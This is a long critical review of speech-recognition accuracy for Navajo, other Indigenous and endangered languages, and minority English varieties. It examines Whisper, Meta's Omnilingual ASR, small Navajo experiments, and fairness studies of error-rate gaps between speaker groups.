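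Whisper gave higher probabilities to the pieces it chose in languages with more training hours, and it ranked the correct piece nearer the top. Liang also compared which pieces appeared most often in each language. Romance languages such as Spanish and Italian resembled one another, and so did several languages with little training data, including Welsh, Lithuanian and Latvian. Liang takes the resemblance among the second group as a sign that Whisper processes poorly resourced languages in a generic way, whatever their structure. The evidence is thin, because Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related and might have grouped together anyway.

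Liang then counted how many different pieces appeared among the top 50 candidates during two hours of speech, this time for 49 languages in several scripts. The number barely correlated with training hours (r = 0.178, not statistically significant). It varied much more by writing system, averaging 22,885 pieces for languages in the Latin alphabet and 10,441 for those in Arabic script. Liang concludes that vocabulary design contributes to the inequality and that more data alone will not remove it.

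The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The count includes wrong candidates, so a guessing system could produce as wide a range of pieces as one that is nearly always right. Liang also left out the 16 languages on which Whisper did worst, with character error rates of 30 percent or more. A shortage of data might matter most for those languages. The results do not contradict the finding that languages with more hours of training data have lower error rates.

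### Long words and the error rate

Word error rate (WER) puts languages with long words at a disadvantage. The Navajo verb *naalnish* means "she or he is working". If a recognizer mistakes the *l* for *ł*, it will output *naałnish*, "you two are working". The WER is 100 percent because the only word is wrong, while the character error rate (CER) is 12.5 percent because one of eight characters is wrong. A single misheard sound in the English sentence *She is working* would usually make one of the three words wrong, for a WER of 33 percent.

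The disadvantage grows with the length of the word. Suppose a recognizer gets each character wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A word of k characters then has at least one error with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p of getting each character wrong is 5 percent, a recognizer will get a four-letter word wrong 19 percent of the time and a twelve-character word such as *nish'náájígo* ("on the right side") wrong 46 percent of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true gap would differ, but two recognizers that identify sounds equally well can still have very different word error rates (WERs). Character error rate (CER) allows a fairer comparison, but it makes the mistake in *naałnish* look trivial even though it changes who is working.

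Radford and colleagues in effect used CER for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese, which do not put spaces between words, but made no such adjustment for languages with long words. Before scoring languages other than English, they replaced punctuation and separate accent marks with spaces. Navajo spelling uses the apostrophe as part of consonants, so this rule would cut *nish'náájígo* into two words and change the word count in the WER formula. It would also split any word that continues after a high-toned nasal vowel such as *ą́*, because computers store that accent as a separate mark. Radford and colleagues call their rules imperfect and say they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write a set for every language.

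### Deciding that a system is ready

Developers judge a new recognizer by its score on standard test sets, some of them very old. TIMIT, from around 1990, contains recordings of 630 Americans, most of them Texas Instruments employees in Dallas, reading ten sentences each. Switchboard, from the same period, contains phone calls among 543 strangers. Both cover several regional accents but under-represent African American English. Their makers did not expect them to be in use thirty years later. Markl and McNulty therefore criticize developers who still rely on them, because a system's score does not reflect how well it works for speakers missing from the test.

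An average can hide a group's high error rate even when the test includes that group. If 95 percent of the words in a test come from speakers with a word error rate of 5 percent, and the rest from speakers with a rate of 30 percent, the overall rate is 6.25 percent. Halving the smaller group's errors would lower the overall rate to 5.5 percent. Reducing the larger group's rate from 5 to 4 percent would lower it to 5.3 percent, so a developer working only to improve the average would work on the larger group first.

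Developers can avoid this by reporting each group's results separately. Radford and colleagues did so in one case, listing Whisper's results on 231 interviews with speakers of African American English as a separate test.

The choice of languages in a test matters in the same way. Whisper had no training data for 20 of the 102 languages in FLEURS, so it could score at most 80.4 percent on the part of the test that asks a system to name the language it hears. Navajo is not in FLEURS, so leaving it out of the training data did not lower Whisper's score.

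## Tests of speech technology on Navajo and other Indigenous languages

The standard test sets do not include Navajo, so companies' published scores do not show how well their software handles it. The available evidence comes from two small experiments on Navajo and from larger tests on other languages with little recorded speech.

### Identifying written Navajo

Software that selects a language automatically has to identify Navajo before processing it. In *Is It Navajo?*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this step with LangID, a Google program that identifies the language of a text. They gave it Navajo sentences from a collection of 10,000, and it labeled them all as unrelated languages, including Icelandic, Polish, Wolof and Lingala. LangID covered more than a hundred languages but no Native American ones, so it could not have labeled them correctly. Shared letters may explain some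 of the errors, since Polish also uses *ł* and *ą*.

The team, from Dartmouth College, then built its own classifier. It collected text in the 20 languages that LangID had wrongly suggested, added Navajo text, and trained a random forest to tell the 21 languages apart. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, in this case 100, each of which sorts a sentence by a series of questions about its features. The classifier labelled 97 percent of 38,458 test sentences correctly, including 1,946 of the 1,975 in Navajo. It did worst on Czech and Slovak, which are closely related.

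This result shows that written Navajo is easy to identify once somebody includes it, using a standard method and roughly 8,000 training sentences. It doesn't mean the classifier is better than Google's program, because choosing among 21 languages is much easier than choosing among more than a hundred.

Both programs worked on text. Hooks and accent marks appear only in writing, so testing whether a program can identify spoken Navajo would require a separate test on recordings. Text identification still affects speech technology indirectly, because developers use it to sort material they collect from the web, as OpenAI did with Whisper's transcripts.

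Yang and colleagues also tried the classifier on 107 sentences in four Apache languages, which are close relatives of Navajo.

| Language | Sentences | Labelled as Navajo |
|---|---|---|
| Western Apache | 25 | 96% |
| Mescalero Apache | 32 | 100% |
| Jicarilla Apache | 13 | 92% |
| Lipan Apache | 37 | 62% |

Yang and colleagues count this as a strength because the classifier generalized to languages that were not in its training data. They suggest that Lipan scored lowest because it belongs to a different branch of the family from Navajo. But the Lipan sample was 37 sentences from a web page of songs, so the type of text or its spelling could equally explain the low score.

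The same figures can be read as evidence of a new default, with Navajo as the label for Western Apache. The classifier had no Apache category, so every label it gave these sentences was wrong, as was every label LangID gave the Navajo sentences. "Navajo" is a better guess than "Icelandic" for a sentence in Western Apache, and it might help a linguist searching the web for Apache texts. But a developer who used the classifier to collect Navajo text would also collect Apache, and Apache speakers would find their language labelled as Navajo. Yang and colleagues list distinguishing closely related languages as future work, and they call the study preliminary because they have not yet worked directly with Native communities.

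### Twelve spoken words

Sutherland and colleagues at the University of New Mexico tested spoken Navajo on a much smaller scale. They knew of no good open dataset, so they made one for a project that teaches science and computing to bilingual children. Ten Native American volunteers, six men and four women, said each of 12 words 20 times, for a total of 2,400 recordings.

Chee, who directs the university's Navajo language program, chose the words. The one-second limit cut the list from 25 candidates to 12 and led the team to shorten *nish'náájígo* to *náájí*. The short form sounds odd because Navajo speakers normally say who or what the direction relates to. The final list is mostly greetings, numbers and directions, and has none of the long verbs that can express what takes a whole sentence in English.

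Sutherland and colleagues do not explain the one-second limit. It may have come from Speech Commands, a Google dataset of one-second clips of English words, which they cite as their precedent for recording in short batches to keep speakers from tiring. Another possible reason is that their software takes each word as an image of fixed size, 63 by 63 measurements of energy across time and frequency. English speakers can say "right" in a fraction of a second, but the limit meant that the Navajo speakers had to say something unidiomatic.

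The team tested the system on three of the speakers, each time training it on the other nine. This is a fairly demanding test because the training recordings didn't include the voice being tested. The simplest of three neural networks got about 9 percent of the words right, hardly better than picking one of the 12 at random. The second got between 70 and 90 percent. The best, a long short-term memory network, which carries information from earlier sounds forward to later ones, got over 90 percent for all three speakers and 100 percent for one of them.

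These scores probably overstate how well the system works. The team tried nine training methods on each network, and with only three test speakers, the best combination may have scored highest partly by luck. The task is also far easier than dictation. The paper describes no category for other words, so the software would presumably label anything else a child said as one of the 12.

In the worst result, all the errors were on three words. Sutherland and colleagues attributed the errors on two of these words to the speaker's pronunciation. The speaker often said the *t* in *yá'át'ééh* ("hello") weakly and ended the word with an *i* sound, like the end of *naaki* ("two"), and also weakened the *d* of *saad* ("word"). The nine other speakers did not share this pronunciation, but they are too few to show whether it was one person's habit or a common way of speaking, in which case the training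 data is at fault.

### Meta's recordings in more than 1,600 languages

Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech system (MMS) transcribes about 1,100 languages. Its successor, Omnilingual ASR, came out in November 2025 and transcribes more than 1,600, including over 500 that no speech recognizer had covered before. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Omnilingual ASR* how they built the newer system and compare it with MMS.

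Like HuBERT, both systems learn first from untranscribed speech. The training program hides short stretches of a recording, and the network has to pick out what belongs in each gap from a set that also contains 100 decoys. In this way it can learn a good deal about how speech sounds in many languages without transcripts. MMS learned from 491,000 hours of untranscribed audio and Omnilingual ASR from 4.3 million. The systems then learn from transcribed recordings. For MMS these were mainly religious, chiefly Bible readings, which exist as both text and audio in an unusually large number of languages.

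Meta also commissioned new recordings for Omnilingual ASR through local organizations, which recruited and paid native speakers. It aimed to record ten speakers per language for an hour each, and the resulting training set has 3,350 hours in 348 languages. Speakers chose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and answered in their own words rather than reading aloud. Meta also helped fund other projects, including work by Mozilla that brought more than 170 language communities into Common Voice.

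Keren and colleagues do not report pay rates. They say they saw no sign that payment pressured anyone into taking part, but they acknowledge that it could and that some communities would rather volunteer.

The recordings were hard to transcribe. Some fluent speakers were not comfortable writing their language, so typists wrote it for them, sometimes from handwritten notes. Speakers recruited by a second supplier checked samples in 206 languages and found that 20 of the collections had the wrong language code.

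Meta included only languages with an established writing system. Navajo has one, but Omnilingual ASR does not support it. The model does support two related languages from the far north of the continent, Dogrib and Gwich'in, as well as Tohono O'odham, Yaqui, Northern Paiute and Plains Cree, but not Cherokee, Hopi or Lakota. Meta clearly did not choose languages by number of speakers, since Navajo has more than any other Native language in the United States. Omnilingual ASR reuses the transcribed recordings used for MMS, so Navajo's absence suggests that MMS did not transcribe it either.

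### Error rates when recordings are scarce

Among the languages it supports, Omnilingual ASR makes far more errors in those with little transcribed training speech. The table gives the character error rate (CER) of the largest model.

| Transcribed speech in training | Languages | Average CER | Languages with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 |
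| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 |

In the bottom group, the software gets more than one in six characters wrong on average, and only 36 percent of the languages have a character error rate below 10 percent.

Speakers of a language that is not on the list can try a version of the model that learns from examples. They supply up to ten short recordings with transcripts, and the model uses these to transcribe the next recording without retraining. Keren and colleagues tested this version on 32 languages that they had kept out of the training data. With ten examples, the average character error rate was 14.4 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the better of two ordinary models that had also never been trained on those languages.

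A Navajo speaker could try this today, but might not find the result very useful. If errors fell independently, a character error rate of 14.4 percent would mean at least one mistake in 71 percent of eight-letter words such as *naalnish* and 85 percent of twelve-character words such as *nish'náájígo*, though clustering would probably lower both figures. The 32 languages may also have been easier than Navajo, since half were well resourced and one, German, has close relatives among the languages the model was trained on.

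Retraining on a single language works better. The team did this for 11 languages, using five to ten hours of speech for each. It reduced the smallest model's CER from 44.3 to 18.8 percent for Igo, a language of Togo, and from 4.5 to 1.7 percent for Puno Quechua, spoken in Peru. The amount of training speech, 7.2 hours for Igo and 9.9 for Puno Quechua, cannot explain most of the difference between the two languages. The retraining took an hour on 32 graphics processors, which Meta can easily afford but a tribal college might not. The finished model is small enough to run on low-power devices.

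### Less than an hour of speech

Many endangered languages do not have even five hours of transcribed speech, partly because transcribing one hour of a newly documented language can take up to 50 hours. In *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck*, Liang and Levow (2025) tested what a speech recognizer can learn from less. They used linguists' field recordings of five languages from the Endangered Languages Archive: Cicipu (Nigeria), Mocho' (Mexico), Toratán (Indonesia), Ulwa (Papua New Guinea) and Upper Napo Kichwa (Ecuador). The recordings were of conversations, folktales and rituals, often with wind or animals in the background, and some speakers mixed in Spanish, Malay or English.

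For each language, Liang and Levow trained two existing models, MMS and XLS-R, on 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes of speech and tested them on another ten minutes. XLS-R had previously been trained on untranscribed speech in 128 languages. MMS made fewer errors with less than an hour of training data, but XLS-R caught up at around an hour, and both improved more slowly after that. Liang and Levow therefore treat one hour as a practical threshold for a linguist who wants a usable system.

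It is unclear why MMS had the early advantage. It was about three times as large as XLS-R and had already learned to transcribe more than a thousand languages. The researchers also trained the two models differently, adjusting all of XLS-R but only a small set of connections added to MMS, called an adapter. Liang, whose dissertation includes the same experiment, credits the adapter with learning more from little data, but the experiment did not isolate its effect from those of model size and earlier training.

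MMS was also trained on several languages related to Upper Napo Kichwa, but Liang and Levow found no sign that its advantage over XLS-R was larger for Kichwa than for the other four languages. Five languages are too few to rule out a modest benefit from related languages, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on Dogrib and Gwich'in will need much less Navajo data.

The amount of speech needed also depended on the language. After training on ten minutes of Cicipu, both models had a CER close to 100 percent, and XLS-R was no better after 30. Cicipu spelling uses 93 characters, compared with 25 to 33 in the other languages, because it marks combinations of tone, nasality and vowel quality. A short recording therefore contains few examples of each character.

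The results are most relevant to linguists who keep working with the same few people, because the training and test recordings often shared speakers. Liang and Levow warn that this overlap may make the models look more accurate than they are. A public phone line has to recognize speech from callers it has no recordings of, as the 12-word Navajo system did. The software can reasonably be expected to save linguists time, but no one timed a linguist correcting its drafts.

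### Tone, nasality and length

Even after two hours of training, both models often missed the contrasts that make Cicipu spelling so complicated. Navajo also marks three of these contrasts: high tone, nasal vowels and long vowels. Liang and Levow calculated the error rate for each contrast by dividing the number of errors by the number of sounds that carried it. Their table gives error rates of 20 to 22 percent for tone and 17 to 18 percent for consonant length, but the text gives 30 to 38 percent for both. The dissertation repeats this mismatch. For nasality, the table and text both give an error rate of about a third.

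Of XLS-R's nasality errors, 70 percent were missing marks and the rest were marks added to vowels that should not have them. Of its tone errors, 48 percent were wrong marks, 32 percent were missing marks and 20 percent were unneeded marks.

In the dissertation, Liang also measured how well XLS-R preserved long sounds. It kept 72 percent of long Cicipu vowels at the right length and shortened or dropped 21 percent. For long Mocho' vowels, the figures were 66 and 31 percent. It lengthened short vowels only 2 or 3 percent of the time. It did worst on long Cicipu consonants, keeping 59 percent and shortening or dropping 33 percent.

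Liang traces this lopsided pattern to the way such models produce text. XLS-R assigns a label to each slice of audio, about 50 times a second, and then merges any run of identical labels into one letter. A vowel that lasts eight slices comes out as a single *a*. To output *aa*, the model has to put a blank label in the middle of the run, and it needs many examples to learn when to do so. With little training data it tends to leave the blank out, so *aa* becomes *a*. A Navajo recognizer of the same design could be expected to shorten vowels too, since Navajo spelling also doubles long vowels.

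Much of this does not show up in an overall error rate. A recognizer could miss a third of the nasal vowels and still have an acceptable CER if nasal vowels are a small share of the text. Liang argues that listing a language as supported is not enough, because the software may still fail on the features that set that language apart.

### From Bible readings to everyday speech

Omnilingual ASR has very low reported error rates for Indigenous languages of the Americas. Keren and colleagues sorted 1,570 languages into 14 groups, partly by family and partly by similarity. The average character error rate (CER) was 2.0 percent for the 83 languages in the group labelled for the Amazon basin and 4.8 percent for the 42 in the North American group. For 209 languages in the Indo-European family, which includes English, Spanish and Hindi, it was 9.1 percent.

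Scores for the Amazonian and Indo-European groups are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the software works better on Amazonian languages than on European ones. The Indo-European group includes many poorly resourced languages of South Asia, and the tests also differed. Much of the language coverage comes from the MMS collection, which has clean recordings of only a handful of speakers per language, most of them reading religious texts. Better-documented languages are also tested with more speakers and noisier audio. Keren and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from different test sets.

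They also measured how well training on the MMS recordings carries over to other speech. One model was trained only on MMS recordings, and another on those and all the other collections. On FLEURS, the set of Wikipedia sentences, the first had a CER of 35.7 percent and the second 12.0 percent. On Common Voice, the figures were 43.4 and 19.6 percent. The MMS recordings covered every language in both tests, so missing languages cannot explain the gap, although the second model had more speech to learn from. A third model, trained on everything except FLEURS, got 21.0 percent on it, which suggests that variety in the recordings helps even when none of them come from the test collection. FLEURS and most of Common Voice are also read aloud, so these figures do not show how well the models handle conversation.

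The choice of test can influence the design of the system as well. Developers of multilingual models decide how often each language appears in training. Keren and colleagues used a common rule, in which a language with n of the collection's N hours is drawn with a probability proportional to:

(n / N)^β

With β at 1, a language with 1,000 hours appears 100 times as often as one with ten hours, and with β at 0 they appear equally often. The team used a similar setting to balance the collections. Putting both at 0 gave the lowest error rates for languages with little data and a CER of 4.5 percent on the MMS recordings, but it did worse on Common Voice and on Babel, a collection with noisier audio. The team settled on 0.25 for languages and 0.5 for collections, which raised the CER on the MMS recordings to 6.1 percent and lowered it on Babel from 27.6 to 25.4 percent. A developer who looked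 only at the average across languages would have chosen 0 for both and produced a system less suited to ordinary recordings.

Background noise seems to be only part of the difficulty. When the team sorted recordings by estimated noise, errors rose sharply only in the noisiest 1 percent and were fairly level across most of the rest. Spontaneous speech also has a different vocabulary from scripture read aloud, and more false starts, repetitions and half-finished sentences.

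The test closest to everyday speech used the new recordings of people answering questions. Thirteen of the languages were already in the older collections, so Keren and colleagues could compare models trained with and without the new recordings. The CER was 11.5 percent with them and 39.5 percent without. Training on similar recordings naturally helps with such a test, but the second figure suggests that a recognizer trained only on available recordings of people reading aloud can do poorly on everyday speech. A Navajo system trained only on Bible readings might transcribe new verses almost perfectly and still get a third of the characters wrong when someone talks about their day.

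## Error rates for Native American and other non-standard English

A Navajo language setting would not help a Navajo teenager who speaks only English. Researchers test how well speech recognizers handle different varieties of English by running the same software on recordings of different groups and comparing the error rates. The recordings have to match in style, and ideally in sound quality and the speakers' age and gender. The closest evidence on Navajo speakers' English comes from two small studies of Yakama speakers in Washington State and a larger dataset that puts all Native Americans in one category.

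### Black and white speakers in 2020

The best-known comparison concerns African American English. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. The average word error rate (WER) was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's had the highest, at 45 and 23 percent. If a WER above 50 percent makes a transcript unusable, the systems failed on 23 percent of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6 percent of the white speakers'.

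The team then looked for the cause and ruled out vocabulary, since the systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99 percent of the words that each group used. The companies kept their language models secret, so the team tested three public ones. The Black speakers' sentences were slightly easier for these models to predict overall, but the models gave *he's a pastor* a much higher probability than *he a pastor*, which one speaker had said.

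Finally, the team compared 206 short phrases, such as *and my mother was a*, that Black and white speakers had both used. The error rates were again about twice as high for Black speakers, so pronunciation or rhythm must be part of the explanation. Koenecke and colleagues call this gap equally large, but only the ratio is similar. Microsoft's error rates on these phrases were 13 percent for Black speakers and 7 percent for white speakers, a gap of 6 percentage points rather than 12. The test therefore does not rule out that grammar contributes to the errors in longer stretches of speech.

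All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so region could also explain some of the difference. But clips with more features of African American English tended to have more errors. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their median error rate of 20 percent was close to the 18 percent for white speakers in Sacramento.

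### Yakama speakers and Microsoft's recognizer

Two studies from the University of Washington avoid the regional problem because all their speakers lived in Washington State. Some were members of the Yakama community, whose homeland is in the south of the state. The sociolinguist Alicia Wassink argues that linguists have tended to study only the endangered languages of Native communities and overlook the English people speak there.

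In *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) found that Microsoft's recognizer made more errors for non-white speakers than for white speakers. Wassink (2021) gave the figures by group in a talk with the same title. The 16 speakers, six of them Yakama, had a conversation, played word games and read a fable aloud. The researchers checked the transcripts by hand and counted 1.6 errors per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for African American speakers, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for Mexican American speakers. The Yakama rate was nearly four times the white rate, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

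Some errors came from pronunciation, as when the recognizer wrote *Madison* for a Yakama speaker's *medicine* and *dig in* for *diggin'*. But about 63 percent of the errors for Yakama speakers fell into categories that Wassink does not associate with any dialect, such as hesitations, run-together phrases like *lotta*, and proper names. The recognizer turned Toppenish, a town on the Yakama Reservation, into *topless*. In the published paper, Wassink and colleagues attribute only 20 percent of all errors to the dialect features they were studying.

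The number of errors depended heavily on speaking style. Across the groups, 70 percent of the errors came from the conversations, and Yakama speakers had significantly fewer errors when they read aloud or played the word games.

### Four commercial systems compared

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested more systems than the earlier study, but on less natural speech. Two men and two women from each of four groups read a list of words, each in the phrase "write ___ today". The table gives the WER for each system.

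| System | White | African American | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. On Apple's system, the Yakama speakers' WER was 10 percentage points higher than the white speakers', or 71 percent higher (24 / 14 = 1.71). Amazon's relative gap was also 71 percent (12 / 7 = 1.71), but its absolute gap was only 5 points. A Yakama customer would get half as many errors from Amazon's system as from Apple's.

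Yakama speakers had a higher error rate than white speakers on all four systems, but on IBM's the difference was only 2 points. IBM's system also had the same error rate for African American and white speakers. Scott and colleagues call the gaps consistent across systems, which overstates what their table supports.

### Which features go with the errors

Scott and colleagues also calculated a phonetic error rate (PER) to find out which pronunciations caused errors. The PER is calculated like the WER, but on speech sounds instead of words. Linguists had already transcribed the sounds each speaker made, and the team compared these transcriptions with the dictionary pronunciation of every word the system returned.

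If someone says *test* and the system writes *tess*, the WER is 100 percent, but only one of the four sounds is missing, so the PER is 25 percent. (Wassink used the same name for a different measure, the number of errors per 100 words.)

The PER was between 42 and 54 percent lower than the WER, depending on the system. Scott and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bias lies mainly in how systems model sound. This is weak evidence, because most wrong words share some sounds with the right ones, whatever caused the mistake. The PER can also count errors in a correct transcription. If a speaker says *tes'* and the system correctly writes *test*, the final *t* counts as an error unless the dictionary lists the shorter pronunciation.

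The team also checked how often errors coincided with particular pronunciations. Many people in the western United States pronounce *cot* and *caught* alike, and the systems sometimes wrote *cot* when an African American speaker who kept the two apart said *caught*. Pronouncing *pin* and *pen* alike coincided with more errors for African American speakers than for white speakers on three of the four systems. The Yakama speakers never distinguished *cot* from *caught*, so that distinction explains none of their errors. The main feature linked to their errors was consonant cluster reduction, as in *tes'* for *test*. It coincided with seven to nine errors on each system, compared with no more than six for any other group, although Yakama speakers reduced clusters less often than white speakers.

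These numbers are too small to explain the gap. Apple's system made 2,753 errors on the Yakama recordings, and only ten coincided with one of these three features. Pronunciation more broadly may still be responsible, since the word list was fixed and little else about the speakers could differ. But the study does not identify which sounds developers would need to work on.

A much larger study of African American English suggests that grammar also affects error rates. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) ran five recognizers on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. They compared the effects of cluster reduction and of omitting *is* or *are*, as in *she happy*. Omitting the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while cluster reduction mostly affected the word it occurred in. When both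 appeared together, their effects added up, with no sign that either made the other worse.

Pronunciation does not explain every error, because a recognizer can identify every sound in *he a pastor* and still write *he's a pastor*. A word list like the one Scott and colleagues used cannot reveal such errors.

### What four speakers per group can show

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers a comparison needs. If individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of σ, and the gap between two groups is δ, then each group needs about n speakers:

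n = 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

The two z values depend on the risks the researcher will accept of reporting a gap that does not exist and of missing a real one. With typical z values, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a gap of 10 points, Herron and colleagues calculate that each group needs about 35 speakers.

The average gap between Yakama and white speakers was about 6 points. By the same calculation, detecting it would take nearly 100 speakers per group. People reading the same word list probably vary less than the calculation assumes, but four speakers would be enough only if the standard deviation were about 3 points. Recording more words from each person helps little because it does not remove the differences between people.

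Scott and colleagues report that the differences between groups were highly significant (p < 0.001), using a model that accounted for repeated measurements of the same speakers. But one Yakama speaker with an unusual voice would make up a quarter of the group. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, with one table listing four speakers in each group and another listing three African American and five Yakama speakers.

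The results are also old. Scott and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in May 2026, but they tested the systems as they were in 2022, and Scott (2023) had already analysed the same four companies' systems in a master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*. The study is reasonable evidence that four widely used systems made more errors for these Yakama speakers, but it cannot give a reliable figure for Yakama English in general, let alone for the English of Navajo speakers.

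### Native American speakers in a larger dataset

Meta's Fair-Speech dataset has enough Native American speakers for a firmer comparison. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record commands for a voice assistant, and 105 of them identified as Native American, American Indian or Alaska Native. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset and reports tests of two versions of Whisper and two of Meta's own models. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests of nine openly available models on the same recordings. The table shows some of the results.

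| Model | Tested by | White | Native American | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Veliche and colleagues | 4.5% | 5.3% | 17.0% |
| Whisper small | Ginjala and colleagues | 10.5% | 9.7% | 18.6% |
| Whisper large-v2 | Veliche and colleagues | 4.0% | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Ginjala and colleagues | 9.4% | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | Ginjala and colleagues | 7.6% | 5.6% | 12.1% |
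| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Ginjala and colleagues | 2.8% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Native American speakers had a lower average error rate than white speakers on six of the nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested and a higher one on the other three, so the averages show no consistent gap.

Averages can mislead, however, because a few people with very high error rates can raise the figure for a whole group. For one of Meta's recognizers, Veliche and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual speakers. The recognizer's WER was 4.1 percent for Native American speakers and 4.0 percent for white speakers, but after the adjustment the Native American error rate was about 47 percent higher than the white rate, with a plausible range of 25 to 72 percent.

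Scoring methods also affect error rates. The two teams got very different results for Whisper small and disagreed about whether it did better for white or Native American speakers. They may have used different rules for standardizing the text before counting errors. A gap of about one percentage point in either direction is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

The dataset has other limits. It records ethnicity but not tribe, and someone who identifies as Native American may not speak any variety of Native American English. Navajo is not among the 20 first languages for which Ginjala and colleagues give separate results. The recordings are also short commands, which people may say more carefully than they speak with family. Ginjala and colleagues say that everyone read the same sentences, but according to Veliche and colleagues, who made the dataset, the speakers chose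 their own words. Differences in wording could therefore account for part of any gap in error rates.

The disadvantage for Black speakers is much clearer, as they had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine models. Herron and colleagues reanalysed the dataset with three recognizers, comparing people who were alike in age, gender and the other recorded characteristics. The apparent gaps between men and women and between age groups disappeared, but the recognizers still made more errors with Black speakers. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted for background noise and found that the differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 versions of the models tested, and that the ratio between the worst and best groups grew by 15 percent on average.

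### Whether newer systems have narrowed the gaps

Speech recognizers have become much more accurate since 2020, but the improvement has been uneven. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The gap between mainstream American English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. Some accents fared much worse on a newer system than on the one before it, by as much as 65 percentage points.

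Whisper provides a milder example. Ginjala and colleagues found that its small version got 17.6 percent of words wrong for speakers with Indian accents. The medium version got 13.2 percent wrong, but the much larger large-v3 got 19.0 percent wrong. Half of large-v3's errors were words the speakers had not said. It sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and it turned one speaker's *grow sea monkeys* into *go and see what happens*.

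Ginjala and colleagues also tested a common worry that the newest recognizers, which use a large language model to produce the text, will do worse with other varieties of English because such models learn mostly from standard written English. The ratio between the highest and lowest error rates by ethnicity was 2.3 for Granite-Speech 8B, which has a large language model, and between 3.1 and 4.0 for the three versions of Whisper, which do not. The models also differ in their training data, so this does not show that language models reduce bias, but it is evidence that they do not necessarily increase it.

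The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers has narrowed in percentage points but widened in relative terms. An older recognizer, wav2vec 2.0, had error rates of 41.6 percent for Black speakers and 26.3 percent for white speakers, a gap of 15 points. For the newer Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the gap was less than 6 points. But the Black speakers' error rate was 58 percent higher than the white speakers' on the older model and three times as high on the newer one. Error rates fell sharply for both groups, but by a larger proportion for white speakers.

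In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) found that errors made up about 10 percent of the transcribed speech of 13 young men with non-standard British accents. The study included no speakers with standard accents, so it does not measure a gap in accuracy between the two groups. But it shows that the remaining errors can be serious, because most of the substituted words changed the meaning.

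### Training on more varied speech

If recognizers do badly with some varieties of English because their training data includes too little of them, adding recordings should help. The largest improvement is between two Meta models, one trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video and the other on more than 2 million hours, most of which other recognizers had transcribed. Veliche and colleagues found that, from the first model to the second, the word error rate (WER) fell from 14.2 to 4.9 percent for Black speakers and from 6.3 to 4.0 percent for white speakers, which cut the gap from about 8 points to 1.

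Data may not explain all of the improvement, since the second model was also nearly six times as large. When Veliche and colleagues accounted for differences between individual speakers, Black speakers' error rate on the second model was still about twice that of white speakers.

Developers can also retrain an existing model on a smaller, more varied collection of speech. For *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues collected 13 hours of podcasts in standard American English, African American English, Chicano English and Spanglish, which mixes English and Spanish. Without retraining, the medium version of Whisper had a WER of 20.5 percent for standard English, 22.4 percent for African American English and 38.2 percent for Chicano English. They retrained four other models on 80 percent of the audio. The WER fell from 35.1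 to 17.8 percent for one version of wav2vec 2.0, and from 52.1 to 43.7 percent for the smallest version of Whisper.

These are averages over all the varieties, and more than three-quarters of the audio came from podcasts in standard English. The retrained models may have improved mainly for standard speakers, so the experiment does not show whether the gap closed.

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports separate results for 26 accents of people who speak English as a second language. Ordinary retraining lowered the error rates, but they remained high for several accents. Training methods designed to even out the errors narrowed the range further, though with one of them the gap between the best and worst groups was still 28.5 percent.

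Training on balanced data does not guarantee equal accuracy across dialects. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a recognizer trained on equal amounts of each dialect still did better on some than on others. In their own tests, larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but were not consistently better at recognizing speech with reduced consonants or missing verbs. They recommend choosing training recordings that contain the specific features a system gets wrong.

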